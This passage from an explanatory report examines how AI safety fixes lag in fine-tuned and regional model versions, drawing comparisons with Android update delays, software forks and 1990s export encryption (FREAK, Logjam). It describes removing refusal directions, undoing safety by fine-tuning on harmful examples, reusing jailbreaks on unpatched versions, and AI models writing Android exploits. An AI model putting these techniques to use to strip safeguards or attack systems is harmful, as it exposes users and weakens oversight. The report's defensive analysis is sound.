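over many prompts x. Here π is the probability a model gives to each possible next token, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the patched model and the safer one make identical predictions.

Developers often can't see another model's probabilities, so Arif and colleagues used its written answers instead. They first trained the prefix to imitate those answers. They then trained it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from M′ and an unsafe one from M, to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. Imitation alone improved safety only a little, and training on the pairs alone made the text worse.

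On a test of toxic language, the patch reduced Llama 2's toxicity score by 69% and slowed the model by 2.5%. A conventional low-rank adapter with about 200 times as many parameters reduced the score by 73% but slowed the model by 24%. On 320 harmful requests, patched versions of three other models had attack success rates close to those of the safer models they imitated.

Patches for different problems do not combine well. The researchers made one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias. The toxicity patch alone reduced the share of test prompts for which Llama 2 produced toxic text from 100% to 43%. Averaging the two patches brought the rate back to 100%. Applying the bias patch after the toxicity patch resulted in 83%, even though the researchers had trained the bias patch with the toxicity patch in place. These results undercut the paper's conclusion that vendors can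 simply join patches together. Retraining a single patch on both problems was the best compromise, at 58%. A regional version that has missed several fixes may therefore need a new combined patch instead of a stack of old ones.

The bias patch alone seemed to eliminate toxicity, but it also badly damaged the quality of the text. An operator who checked only the safety score would have considered the patch a great success.

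### A safety direction from the base model

Seth and colleagues stopped a model from refusing by removing one direction from its internal activity. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead measure a safety direction in the original, well-behaved model and use it to strengthen safety in versions that other people have fine-tuned.

In its basic form, the safety direction **v** is the average activity on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Han and Takahashi store it as a rank-1 change to the model's weights. If **W** is a table of weights, a rank-1 change turns it into **W** + **ab**ᵀ, where **a** and **b** are lists of numbers. For an input **x**, the output changes from **Wx** to **Wx** + (**b**·**x**)**a**. In the simplest construction, **a** is the safety direction, so this patch can change the model's activity only along that direction, and **b** determines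 how much it changes for a given input. The patch needs no further training, and an operator can attach or remove it.

The researchers tested the patch on models that people had published online as well as on models made for the experiment. They used fifteen tests to measure four things: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general knowledge and reasoning. Eight models derived from a small Llama model scored an average of 4.2 points below the original across the four measures. The patch recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55%. On resistance to harmful requests alone, the models had lost 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, which made them more resistant than the original.

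Those averages overstate the damage from fine-tuning, because one of the eight was the raw base model from before Meta's safety training. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1. Two of the remaining seven were better overall than the original. One of them, Vikhr, a version for Russian speakers, was about six points better at resisting harmful requests. Adapting a model to another language doesn't always weaken it, so a developer should measure a regional version before patching it.

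On average, the fine-tuned Qwen models had not become less safe, but they refused too many harmless questions. The patch recovered about 36% of their overall loss, but gains in safety came with more unnecessary refusals and a greater loss of ability than with Llama. Han and Takahashi warn that an attacker could use a published safety direction to remove refusals. They do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it or can see the model's weights.

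### TRACE: a weight change for fine-tuned models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed a patch for this arrangement, which resembles a national ChatGPT that OpenAI trains and hosts. If θ<sub>base</sub> is the original weights, Δ the change from the customer's training and φ the patch, the company runs

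θ<sub>deployed</sub> = θ<sub>base</sub> + Δ + φ.

Earlier methods often made φ by training a deliberately unsafe model and subtracting its weights from those of the original. The company then had to decide how strongly to apply the difference. Too little left the model unsafe, and too much damaged the customer's work. TRACE instead trains φ in advance to cope with many degrees of damage. It alternates between two steps:

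1. Update the model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary tasks, so that it becomes slightly less safe. The patch is off during this step.
2. Freeze the model, switch on the patch, and train the patch on refusals and ordinary tasks, so that it restores safety without spoiling the tasks.

The company makes one patch for each base model, using a series of increasingly damaged models that the patch must repair. It can then add the patch to any customer's version in about half a second, without seeing the customer's data.

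Li and colleagues tested it on two models after fine-tuning them on harmful examples, alone or mixed with useful tasks. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to a separate set of harmful requests. "Best other" is the highest result among six earlier methods.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1: no repair | Best other | TRACE | Qwen3.5: no repair | Best other | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
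| 100 harmful examples | 18 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 44 | 100 |
| 500 harmful examples | 10 | 67 | 100 | 5 | 53 | 100 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 23 | 100 | 2 | 38 | 100 |
| Harmful plus dialogue summaries | 11 | 98 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 98 |
| Harmful plus database queries | 20 | 98 | 98 | 4 | 100 | 94 |
| Harmful plus maths | 12 | 98 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

TRACE's main advantage is consistency. An earlier method, SafeDelta, did as well or slightly better on several of the mixed sets, but scored only 12% to 44% on the purely harmful sets. TRACE never fell below 94%, and it changed accuracy on the useful tasks by at most 1.7 percentage points.

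All of these results come from models trained on harmful examples, whereas a ministry would probably supply harmless ones. The damage would usually be milder, so the patch might be stronger than the model needs. Accuracy at summaries, database queries and maths is also a weak check for excessive caution, because these tasks rarely sound dangerous. A developer would need to check that a patched national version still answers innocent questions about medicine or security in the local language.

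### Why a patch for one base model may not fit another

The most obvious obstacle is size. A prefix for Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers per token, but the smallest Llama 3.2 uses 2,048, so the patch doesn't fit. Weight changes have the same problem whenever two models' tables have different dimensions.

Even when their dimensions match, two models that start from different random weights develop different internal coordinates. The same list of numbers may describe a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in one model, but a direction that has more to do with grammar in another. If the coordinates are unrelated, the overlap between the transferred direction and the correct one is typically about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For *d* = 4,096, that is 1/64, so less than 2% of the push goes the right way. The rest could disturb the model in unpredictable ways.

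Fine-tuned versions of one base model are much easier to patch because they start with the same internal coordinates, which fine-tuning usually shifts only a little. The shift can still matter, and Han and Takahashi cite research in which a base model's refusal directions worked poorly after further training. They also cite work that translated directions between model families by learning a map from one model's activity to the other's.

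The method for making a patch transfers between models better than the patch itself. Arif and colleagues used Aya, a multilingual model, as the safe example for patches to both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the improvements were similar. They had to train a separate prefix for each model, but the one for Llama 2 took only 1.7 hours, so computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle for a small model. Somebody still has to keep supporting the old base model, obtain examples of the new attack, and test the result.

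The number of patches a company needs depends on how many base models it uses. Ten national fine-tunes of one model might share a patch. Apple's product in China combines Apple's own model with Alibaba's Qwen, so it would need at least two. A European company still using Llama 3 could not rely on a patch that Meta made for Llama 4.

### A worked example of fix lag

Suppose somebody publishes a jailbreak on day 0 that affects a developer's lead version, a copy on a cloud platform, and a local fine-tune that another organisation runs on its own servers. The developer fixes the lead version on day 14, and the cloud platform installs the fix on day 18. The organisation running the fine-tune needs a separate patch, tests it in its own language, and installs it on day 74. These figures are invented, but measured delays in ordinary software can be just as long.

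The expected number of harmful answers from a version is its daily requests multiplied by its days of exposure, the share of requests that are attacks, and the attack success rate. Assume that one request in 100,000 uses the jailbreak, and that it works 20% of the time on the lead version and the cloud copy but 40% of the time on the fine-tune, whose refusals are weaker.

| Version | Fix lag | Days exposed | Requests a day | Requests while exposed | Expected harmful answers |
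|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead version | – | 14 | 10 million | 140 million | 280 |
| Cloud copy | 4 days | 18 | 2 million | 36 million | 72 |
| Local fine-tune | 60 days | 74 | 200,000 | 14.8 million | 59 |

The lead version gives the largest number of harmful answers because it is so popular, even though it is repaired first. The local fine-tune gives more than ten times as many as the lead version relative to its daily traffic. A developer that looks only at totals would work on repairing the lead version a few days sooner, while a regulator in the fine-tune's country would care more about the 60-day delay in repairing the fine-tune.

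The totals also assume that attackers keep targeting the same version. The lead version receives 100 attacks a day and the fine-tune receives two. If 20 of those 100 move to the fine-tune once the lead version is safe, the fine-tune receives 22 a day for 60 days. Its expected total rises from 59 harmful answers to about 540, nearly twice the lead version's total.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many requests a suspension would turn away for each harmful answer it prevented. Switching off the lead version from day 3 to day 14 would have prevented 220 harmful answers and turned away 110 million requests, or 500,000 per harmful answer. That would be absurd for a jailbreak that helps with routine debugging but might be reasonable for one that helps to shut down a power grid. If attackers do move to the fine-tune, switching it off from day 14 to day 74 would turn away only about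 23,000 requests per harmful answer prevented, but the developer can't do this because the fine-tune runs on somebody else's servers.

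## Update delays in Android phones and forked software

Some Samsung phones normally get fixes 60 days late, the same lag as in the hypothetical example of the local fine-tune. Phone makers and open-source programmers publish dated records of their updates, so researchers can measure how long a fix takes to get from an original product to its variants.

Google develops the Android operating system, which runs on more than three billion devices, and other companies adapt it for their own phones. Google publishes security fixes in a bulletin, phone makers work them into their own versions of Android, and mobile carriers sometimes have to approve the resulting update. A phone maker is therefore in much the same position as an organisation that runs a fine-tuned copy of another company's model.

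### Samsung's 20,000 variations

For *50 Shades of Support*, Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) collected about 367,000 update records from 2014 to 2023, covering 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. About 97% of the records are Samsung's. They cover 97 countries and 109 carriers. Samsung has to prepare and test about 20,000 variations of each security update for different combinations of model, country and carrier.

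Samsung usually updates a new phone monthly, then quarterly, then twice a year. The researchers measured the delay between Google publishing a set of fixes and Samsung releasing an update that contained them. Users who put off installing the update wait longer for the fixes.

| Samsung's support schedule | Monthly | Quarterly | Twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 25 days | 42 days | 62 days |
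| Average number of updates received | 33 | 9 | 4 |
| Median time between updates | 30 days | 53 days | 91 days |

The delays in the table understate the wait for phones on slower schedules, because those phones don't get a separate update for each of Google's monthly bulletins. A phone that gets an update every 91 days receives the fixes from about three bulletins at once. If the newest fixes are 62 days old, the others are about 92 and 122 days old, so the average fix arrives after roughly three months. For some models, the delay reached 300 days while Samsung still listed them as supported.

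Many users get updates sooner than this. Microsoft looked at the 100 Android models most common in Intune, its service for managing employees' phones. Most had an update available in the same month as Google's bulletin or the month after. However, phones that employers manage are probably newer than average.

### Differences between countries

Among Samsung phones on the monthly schedule, those for Luxembourg, Russia, Switzerland, Uzbekistan and India received the most updates, about 38 each, with delays of 18 to 21 days. Those for Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica received the fewest, 15 to 17, with delays of 46 to 52 days. Support lasted about three years in both groups.

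National wealth doesn't explain the whole pattern. On the quarterly schedule, Sweden, Norway and Belgium were among the five countries with the fewest updates, while Albania and Vietnam were among those with the most. These countries are the extremes of a long list, so chance probably exaggerates the gaps. The gaps may also partly reflect differences in the mix of models Samsung sells in each country.

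Xiaomi provided updates for its phones for an average of 274 days in China and 136 days in other regions, or 170 days across all its phones. Its average delay in releasing updates was similar everywhere, between 25 and 33 days, because it prepared each set of fixes for all regions at about the same time. Xiaomi's record suggests that a company can maintain several regional versions without updating some much later than others, at least while it supports them.

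Phones with the same product name can receive updates for very different lengths of time in different countries. The Hungarian version of Samsung's Galaxy S20 FE 5G got its last update in October 2020, while a Bulgarian version was still receiving them in March 2023. Acar and colleagues could not establish why regions differ, because the manufacturers give no public explanation.

*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, analysed 567,000 records for 904 devices from six manufacturers in 98 countries. It also found notable differences in timing between manufacturers, device types and regions. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies and the periods overlap almost completely, so the follow-up is not a fully independent check.

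### What happens when updates stop

Acar and colleagues estimated that a phone that no longer gets updates has 76 known flaws on average after three months and 382 after two years, about 50 of them critical. Attackers can exploit 89% of the flaws without any action by the user, and about 27% over a network.

The researchers got these numbers by matching published flaws to each phone's Android version and chips. They did not test whether an attack would work on each phone, so the figures are closer to a count of likely weaknesses than of proven ones.

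Phones can also miss fixes while they are officially supported. Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 5G for monthly updates, but four versions for American carriers had received none for almost ten months. Researchers matched those phones to 142 flaws for which fixes already existed, including six critical ones that an attacker could exploit remotely.

### Fixes that begin in Linux

Android's core, called the kernel, comes from Linux, an open-source operating system. Linux programmers can fix a flaw long before the fix reaches any phone. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a fix exists but the companies that depend on it haven't yet put it into their products.

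The measured update delay for Google's Pixel phones depends on where the measurement starts. Acar and colleagues measured from Android's bulletins and found that Pixels received every monthly update without delay. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, measured from the original fix in Linux. They tracked 17 flaws that they had confirmed an ordinary Android app could exploit, and counted each flaw separately for each Pixel model it affected. Google fixed eight cases during the study, with a median delay of 181 days and a minimum of at least 60. Nine other cases were still unfixed when the study ended.

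Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers had selected exploitable flaws. But the results differ from the earlier study's because only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's bulletins. A phone could have every fix in the bulletins and still lack fixes for the other 14.

Regular updates did not solve the problem either. Google maintains several branches of the Android kernel, and a phone can stay on one that receives only selected fixes. A branch that fixed one flaw was available on 1 July 2026. By 15 September, Google had released three software updates for the Pixel 10, two of which changed the kernel, but none included the fix.

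Studies can also underestimate delays if they count only the fixes that arrived. In Google's shared kernel branches, the median delay for completed fixes was 21.5 days. When Shehada and Qian included fixes that were still pending or that Google had abandoned, the median rose to at least 71.4 days.

### From Vim to Neovim

A fork is a copy of a program that is developed separately from the original. Neovim, for example, is a 2014 fork of the text editor Vim. In *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied 6,487 changes that Neovim's developers had carried over from Vim over nearly ten years.

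About half of the changes took more than 180 days. The 134 security fixes the researchers examined were faster, with a median of 37 days, but over a quarter of them still took more than three months. One serious memory flaw remained in Neovim for 64 days after it became public, even though the public record linked to both Vim's fix and a working demonstration of the flaw.

The 134 fixes covered about three quarters of the 175 security flaws recorded for Vim since Neovim began. Some of the other 41 may not affect Neovim. Any that do would make the true median longer than 37 days, because the calculation leaves out fixes that never arrived.

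Neovim's developers usually can't copy a fix from Vim unchanged, because the two programs have diverged. In one case, Vim's developers fixed a bug in how a function set an option to "false". Neovim had the same bug, but its version of the function used a different type of variable and lacked some of Vim's conditions. Although the fix was only a few lines long, it took 568 days to reach Neovim.

Pan and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to adapt such changes, and it correctly adapted 131 of 310 (42%). Newer models can probably adapt more, so review and release would account for a larger share of the delay.

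### Forks that never get the fix

Neovim is well known and has active developers. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2026) looked for neglected forks by searching a public archive of software for copies that contained a known flaw but not its recorded fix. They then narrowed the results to forks that people were likely to use.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Latest version appears to lack a known fix | 1.7 million forks |
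| Fork is popular on GitHub | 1,364 forks |
| Flaw is severe, fork is active and still contains the affected files | 86 forks, with 586 possible flaws |
| Fix is clearly recorded and the fork shows no sign of having copied it | 41 forks, with 195 possible flaws |
| Manual inspection finds no equivalent fix | 135 likely flaws |
| Maintainers confirm the flaw | 9 of the 13 cases with a reply |

Most of the 1.7 million forks are probably abandoned or personal copies that matter to nobody else. But the filters also removed forks with a few real users, less severe flaws, and flaws whose records were too vague to check, so the 135 likely flaws are not a total for all forks. They are also concentrated, since a single fork accounted for 100 of the 195 cases the researchers inspected.

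Some maintainers responded quickly. The maintainers of Sony's Linux fork for Xperia phones fixed two flaws within days. Most replies, though, came from less active projects whose maintainers acknowledged the problem but lacked the resources to deal with it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, focused on 3,820 active forks of popular projects and traced about 34,000 changes from creation, through acceptance into the original program, to adoption by the last fork that took them up. The median change took about three days to complete this process, but a tenth took more than 50. Waiting for forks to adopt accepted changes made up 72.9% of the total time. Frequent updating did not guarantee short delays, as 414 forks had taken in changes more than 1,000 times and still had average delays of over ten days.

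Those times include only changes that were eventually carried over. When the researchers checked 153 cases in which a security improvement seemed to be missing from a related program, they confirmed 83 (54%) as potential vulnerabilities. This doesn't mean that 54% of forks are vulnerable, because an automated tool had already selected the cases as likely gaps.

The danger is greater when users don't know that maintenance has stopped. The most widely used fork of async-tar, a library for unpacking archive files, had already been effectively abandoned when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in 2025. Its users had to switch to a different fork rather than wait for an update.

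### Why the delays occur

Supporting more variants takes more work, but the number of variants alone doesn't determine how long updates are delayed. According to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025), Google makes few phones and updates them regularly, while manufacturers with large ranges and heavily customised versions of Android struggle to issue monthly updates. Xiaomi, however, prepared updates for ten regions together, which kept delays similar across them.

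In 2018 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reported that some manufacturers never issued a patch, perhaps because of the time and cost, and that others issued patches late because several companies had to develop and test them together. Acar and colleagues found that carriers made little difference to the delay. Samsung phones tied to a carrier waited 29 days for monthly updates, compared with 26 for other phones.

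Google has responded by reducing the number of fixes that manufacturers must handle each month. It now reserves the monthly bulletins for the most urgent flaws and publishes most other fixes quarterly. The July 2025 bulletin contained no fixes, and September's contained 119. This schedule gives manufacturers more time to test, but it also increases the risk that details of a flaw will leak before phones receive the fix.

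Divergence makes each fix harder to carry over, as with Neovim, but it can occasionally make a fix unnecessary. Lefeuvre and colleagues discarded 43% of the possible flaws at one stage because the fork no longer had all the files that the original fix had changed.

Commercial priorities also determine who gets fixes. According to a National Law Review summary of the FTC's findings, every manufacturer in the inquiry concentrated support on newer products, and several favoured their more expensive and popular devices. Xiaomi's longer support in China, its home market, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Volunteer projects face a similar limit when they have too few people to follow every change in the original software.

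Sometimes the people responsible for a variant don't know that it needs a fix. For the flaws that Pan and colleagues studied, public databases listed only Vim, so a security scanner looking for "Neovim" would have missed them. To address this problem, Project Zero announces a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it, giving the product's name and the disclosure deadline but no technical details. Willis hopes that this will prompt companies that depend on the product to ask about the fix earlier.

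### Code patches and model fixes

The Android figures probably overstate how long fixes take to reach AI models that the developer hosts. Google can send fixes directly to phones only for certain separate components of Android, and needs manufacturers' help with the rest. A developer that hosts all its regional versions doesn't have to wait for manufacturers, carriers or users.

An AI developer also has far fewer versions to maintain than Samsung. If Samsung issued 20,000 variations every month, it would have to prepare 240,000 a year. A developer that issued a weekly fix for each of ten regional models would have to prepare 520. The developer could therefore spend, and would need to spend, much more on testing each one.

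A code patch changes particular instructions. Vim's correction, for instance, changed how one function handled true and false values, and a programmer could read the new lines and find the other parts of the editor that used the function. Patches sometimes break something unexpected, but most of the program still carries out the same instructions.

A language model uses many of the same weights to answer a request for malware, answer questions about medicine and write in Arabic, so a change meant to improve one answer can alter many others. For example, training a small Llama model on ordinary code weakened its refusals. Tests of a model fix therefore have to cover behaviour that seems unrelated to the original problem.

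Carrying a fix from one set of weights to another is also different from adapting code. Neovim's developers can read a repair made for Vim, understand its purpose and rewrite it. If an AI developer releases a new model with weights θ<sub>new</sub> in place of θ<sub>old</sub>, the operator of a national fine-tune can calculate

θ<sub>new</sub> − θ<sub>old</sub> = Δ<sub>safety</sub> + Δ<sub>everything else</sub>.

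The operator knows the total difference but not its two parts. Adding all of it to the fine-tune might bring in the safety fix, but it might also undo some of the local training. A separate safety patch avoids this problem if the developer supplies one for the right base model.

Safeguard classifiers are more like the Android components that Google can update directly, because they too are separate from the part that the local operator customises.

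A public code fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it in products that still lack the fix. Shehada and Qian gave publicly available AI models the Linux fixes, and in successful cases the models produced a working attack on Android in a median of 14.3 hours, at a cost of about $321. A delay of several months in applying fixes is therefore more dangerous than it was when such work required a specialist. Updates to hosted AI models reveal less, because the changed weights aren't published. However, someone who already has a jailbreak can notice that it has stopped working on the lead version and try it on the regional ones.

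Known weaknesses may also accumulate more slowly in an old AI model than in an old phone. Newly discovered Android flaws often affect older phones because old and new versions share much of their code. But in Mitra's experiment with four generations of Gemma, attacks found on one generation rarely worked word for word on another. A national fine-tune of the current model would have less of this protection because it shares a base with the lead version.

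Forks are the closer comparison for a model that a ministry or local company runs on its own servers. The operator has to learn of a fix, adapt it and test it, perhaps with a small team. The operator's own repairs may not reach the original developer either. In Zhu and colleagues' study, developers of the median fork had offered only about 7% of its changes to the original project. Most rejected contributions failed because they were duplicates, broke the project's procedures or conflicted with its plans. A local team that repaired a jailbreak could easily leave the lead version and the other regional ones exposed.

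Commercial priority is likely to matter for AI as much as for phones, because a version for a small country brings in less money than the lead version but may need nearly as much testing. The FTC recommended that manufacturers consider guaranteeing a minimum support period and telling customers when it is about to end. A government that buys a national model could ask for the same, along with a limit on how long fixes can lag, but it would have to check that the supplier complied. In 2021 Samsung promised at least four years of security updates for a list of devices. Acar and colleagues later found that 343 of the 8,033 variants of those devices, about 4%, had received none in the previous year.

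## Encryption made weaker for some countries

In the 1990s, US law required American companies to weaken the encryption in products they sold in some countries. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but the weak encryption stayed in widely used software. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could exploit it against people anywhere, including in the United States.

### The 512-bit limit

Netscape, which made an early web browser, developed a system called SSL in the mid-1990s to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. Its successor, TLS, still does this job. One of the methods in SSL was RSA. A website that uses RSA publishes a number *e* and a much larger number *n*, the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. A browser encrypts a secret *m* by computing

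*c* = *m*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*,

which is the remainder after dividing *m*<sup>*e*</sup> by *n*. The website recovers *m* using a private number *d*, for which *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Anyone who can factor *n* into *p* and *q* can calculate *d* and read the secret.

The export rules limited *n* to 512 bits (155 decimal digits). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the aim was to let the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, read foreign traffic while leaving the encryption good enough for business. Longer keys are much harder to break. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues estimated in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that a single processor core would take about ten months to factor a 512-bit number and more than a million years to factor a 1,024-bit number.

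American websites served both domestic visitors, whose browsers supported strong encryption, and foreign visitors, whose browsers supported only the weaker export kind. SSL's designers therefore had the browser send a list of the encryption methods it supports, from which the server picks one. In theory, a server that supports both strong and export encryption uses export encryption only when the browser supports nothing better.

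Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. According to Green, they easily got past the location checks on downloads of browsers with strong encryption, or wrote their own. RSA Security, an American company, hired foreign developers to build its encryption software because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

The 512-bit limit was out of date before the government dropped it. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999 (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017, *A Messy State of the Union*). TLS 1.0 became a standard that same year and still included the export modes. The next version deprecated them, but many programmers kept the old code in their encryption libraries, the shared software that browsers and servers rely on, so that the libraries would still work with older systems.

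### How FREAK worked

In 2015, some servers still accepted export encryption, which was a risk even though modern browsers no longer offered it. Beurdouche and colleagues discovered this when they tested eight encryption libraries by sending them messages in the wrong order. They found serious flaws in six. The best known is FREAK, short for "factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT keys".

The attacker needs control of some part of the network between the browser and the website. The operator of a public wireless network has it, for example. The attack then goes as follows:

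1. The browser requests ordinary RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request to export RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key.
4. The browser should reject this key, because it never requested one. A flawed browser accepts it.
5. The attacker factors the key, recovers the secret that the browser sends, and can then read and alter the whole connection.

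TLS has a final check in which each side confirms that both saw the same messages. The check doesn't stop the attack, because it depends on the secret the attacker has just recovered.

The flaw came from combining two modes in the same code. Suppose one mode expects message A and then B, while another expects C and then D. To reuse code, a programmer might write a program that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. It handles both modes correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, a sequence that belongs to neither mode and nobody has shown to be secure. In FREAK, the message containing a temporary 512-bit key belonged only to the export mode, but some libraries also accepted it during an ordinary RSA connection.

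Factoring one of these export keys took about 7.5 hours and cost $104 in rented computing power. Doing this for every connection would have been too slow and expensive, but attackers usually didn't need to. *The FREAK crypto downgrade attack* (Edge, 2015) explains that Apache, a popular web server, by default created one export key when it started and reused it until the next restart. An attacker who intercepted a million vulnerable connections in that time would have paid about a hundredth of a cent for each.

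The export mode was far more common than security specialists had assumed. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned about 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates and found that 36.7% of them, about five million, still supported export RSA. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) gives the figures for 3 March 2015, the day the attack was announced, and for a later scan.

| Servers that accepted export RSA | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
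|---|---|---|
| With browser-trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers with encrypted web pages | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Most of the vulnerable sites with trusted certificates belonged to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that host pages for many other organisations. That probably explains the steep fall in the first row, since a few companies could fix millions of sites. The popular domains had many separate operators, and the share of them that was vulnerable hardly changed between the two scans.

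These percentages count servers, not people, and an attack also required a flawed browser. Safari, Internet Explorer and several versions of Chrome had the flaw, but Firefox and Chrome for Windows did not. David Adrian, who helped to analyse the scans, told Threatpost (2016) that probably nobody had exploited FREAK or the related attacks, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. The researchers proved that the danger existed, but nobody has measured how much harm it did.

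### Logjam and the limits of fixing the browser

Two months after FREAK, researchers announced Logjam, which attacks a different method, Diffie–Hellman. The browser and server share a prime *p* and a number *g*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, and the server picks a secret *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Both can then calculate *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. An eavesdropper would have to work out *a* or *b*, which is very difficult if *p* is large. In the export mode, *p* had at most 512 bits.

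As in FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request so that the server chooses the export mode. The server signs its numbers, but the signature doesn't cover the name of the mode. The server's message also has the same format as an ordinary one, so the browser treats the small prime as a normal choice. Even a browser that followed the standard was therefore vulnerable, and its only defence was to refuse small primes.

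Most of the work of breaking Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime *p*, and many servers shared the same primes. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4% of the sites with encryption supported the export mode, and 92.3% of those used one of two primes. After about a week of preparation for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

To fix the browsers, their developers had to decide which primes were too small to accept, as well as correct faulty code. Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera had accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari had accepted primes as small as 16 bits.

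### Why Americans were exposed

An American using a browser with strong encryption to visit an American site could still end up with the weak encryption that Congress and the export authorities had never intended for Americans. The vulnerable sites included the NSA's own. This happened because the servers supported both strong and weak encryption, the two computers chose between them for each connection, and an attacker on the network could interfere with that choice without the user seeing anything unusual in the browser.

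Weak encryption in some countries does not automatically endanger people in others. If the export browsers had connected only to separate servers, and the strong browsers and their servers had contained no export code, FREAK and Logjam could not have affected Americans, though foreigners would still have had weak encryption. But separate servers would have defeated much of the web's purpose of letting anyone visit the same site.

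The government also assumed that only an organisation like the NSA could break a 512-bit key. That became less true every year as computers and factoring methods improved. The code remained after the rule was repealed, and no one was responsible for checking that it had been removed. Fifteen years later, attackers could break a 512-bit key for $104.

### Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection

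Apple's response to a British order in 2025 shows a different way to give one country less protection. Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature of iCloud, Apple's online storage service. When someone turns it on, only their own devices hold the keys to most of their stored data. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can decrypt the data if a government legally requires it.

In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the UK had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud data. From 21 February, new UK users could no longer turn on Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025). The change affects ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups. Apple still end-to-end encrypts another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health data, as well as iMessage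 and FaceTime.

Apple cannot turn off the feature for UK users who had already turned it on. Apple said that these users would have to turn it off themselves within a certain period to keep using iCloud, but on 19 November 2026 it had still not set a deadline, according to a MacRumors report cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Therefore, only UK users who had not turned the feature on in time have lost the option.

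The legal dispute is still open. The first order reportedly covered users worldwide. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported that the UK issued a second order in September, covering only British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that the public doesn't know whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The US order to cut foreign nationals off from Claude Fable 5 raised a similar problem.

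Apple began a second legal challenge in July 2026, after its first ended because of a change in circumstances, according to the tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). On 19 November, the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple an order, but did not confirm what the order requires. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a hearing on whether the order is lawful is due in the first half of 2027. The government argues that Apple has lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the order only requires it to remain able to do so.

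Apple's change does not meet the conditions that made FREAK possible. No known attack lets someone on the network switch a French user's account to the British settings, and the French user's keys remain on their devices. The withdrawal can still affect people abroad indirectly. If a Parisian messages a friend in London, the friend's backup may contain the conversation, and Apple can decrypt that backup. But the same is true of a friend in any country who never turned on the feature.

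Privacy International argues that weakening encryption for anyone creates flaws that hostile actors will exploit everywhere. This argument is much stronger against a backdoor into a worldwide system than against withdrawing an optional feature. Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. If it had complied with the reported worldwide order by redesigning iCloud for everyone, the result would have been closer to export encryption.

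### When an AI service has the same problem

A weaker regional version of an AI model can put people outside that region at risk if requests from elsewhere can reach it. Location settings, resellers and automatic fallbacks could all let those requests through.

Grok's image generator is the clearest documented example of a shared AI service with different safeguards by location. In January 2026, after a backlash over sexualised images of women and children, X said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported. X also announced a worldwide block on editing photos of real people to put them in such clothing, but Grok was still allowed to generate new images of this kind where no law forbade it.

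Cyber Daily objected that people commonly use VPNs to get round location blocks. VPN downloads rose in the UK in 2025 after adult websites had to check visitors' ages, according to Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown*. TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that the new editing restriction was easy to bypass, but did not say that people had done so by changing their apparent location. The Grok case shows that a service can have a weaker mode for some places, but not how many people elsewhere used it.

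The victim of a Grok image may live in a country that forbids such images. The British setting does not protect a woman in London if someone creates the image through a connection that appears to come from a country without such a law.

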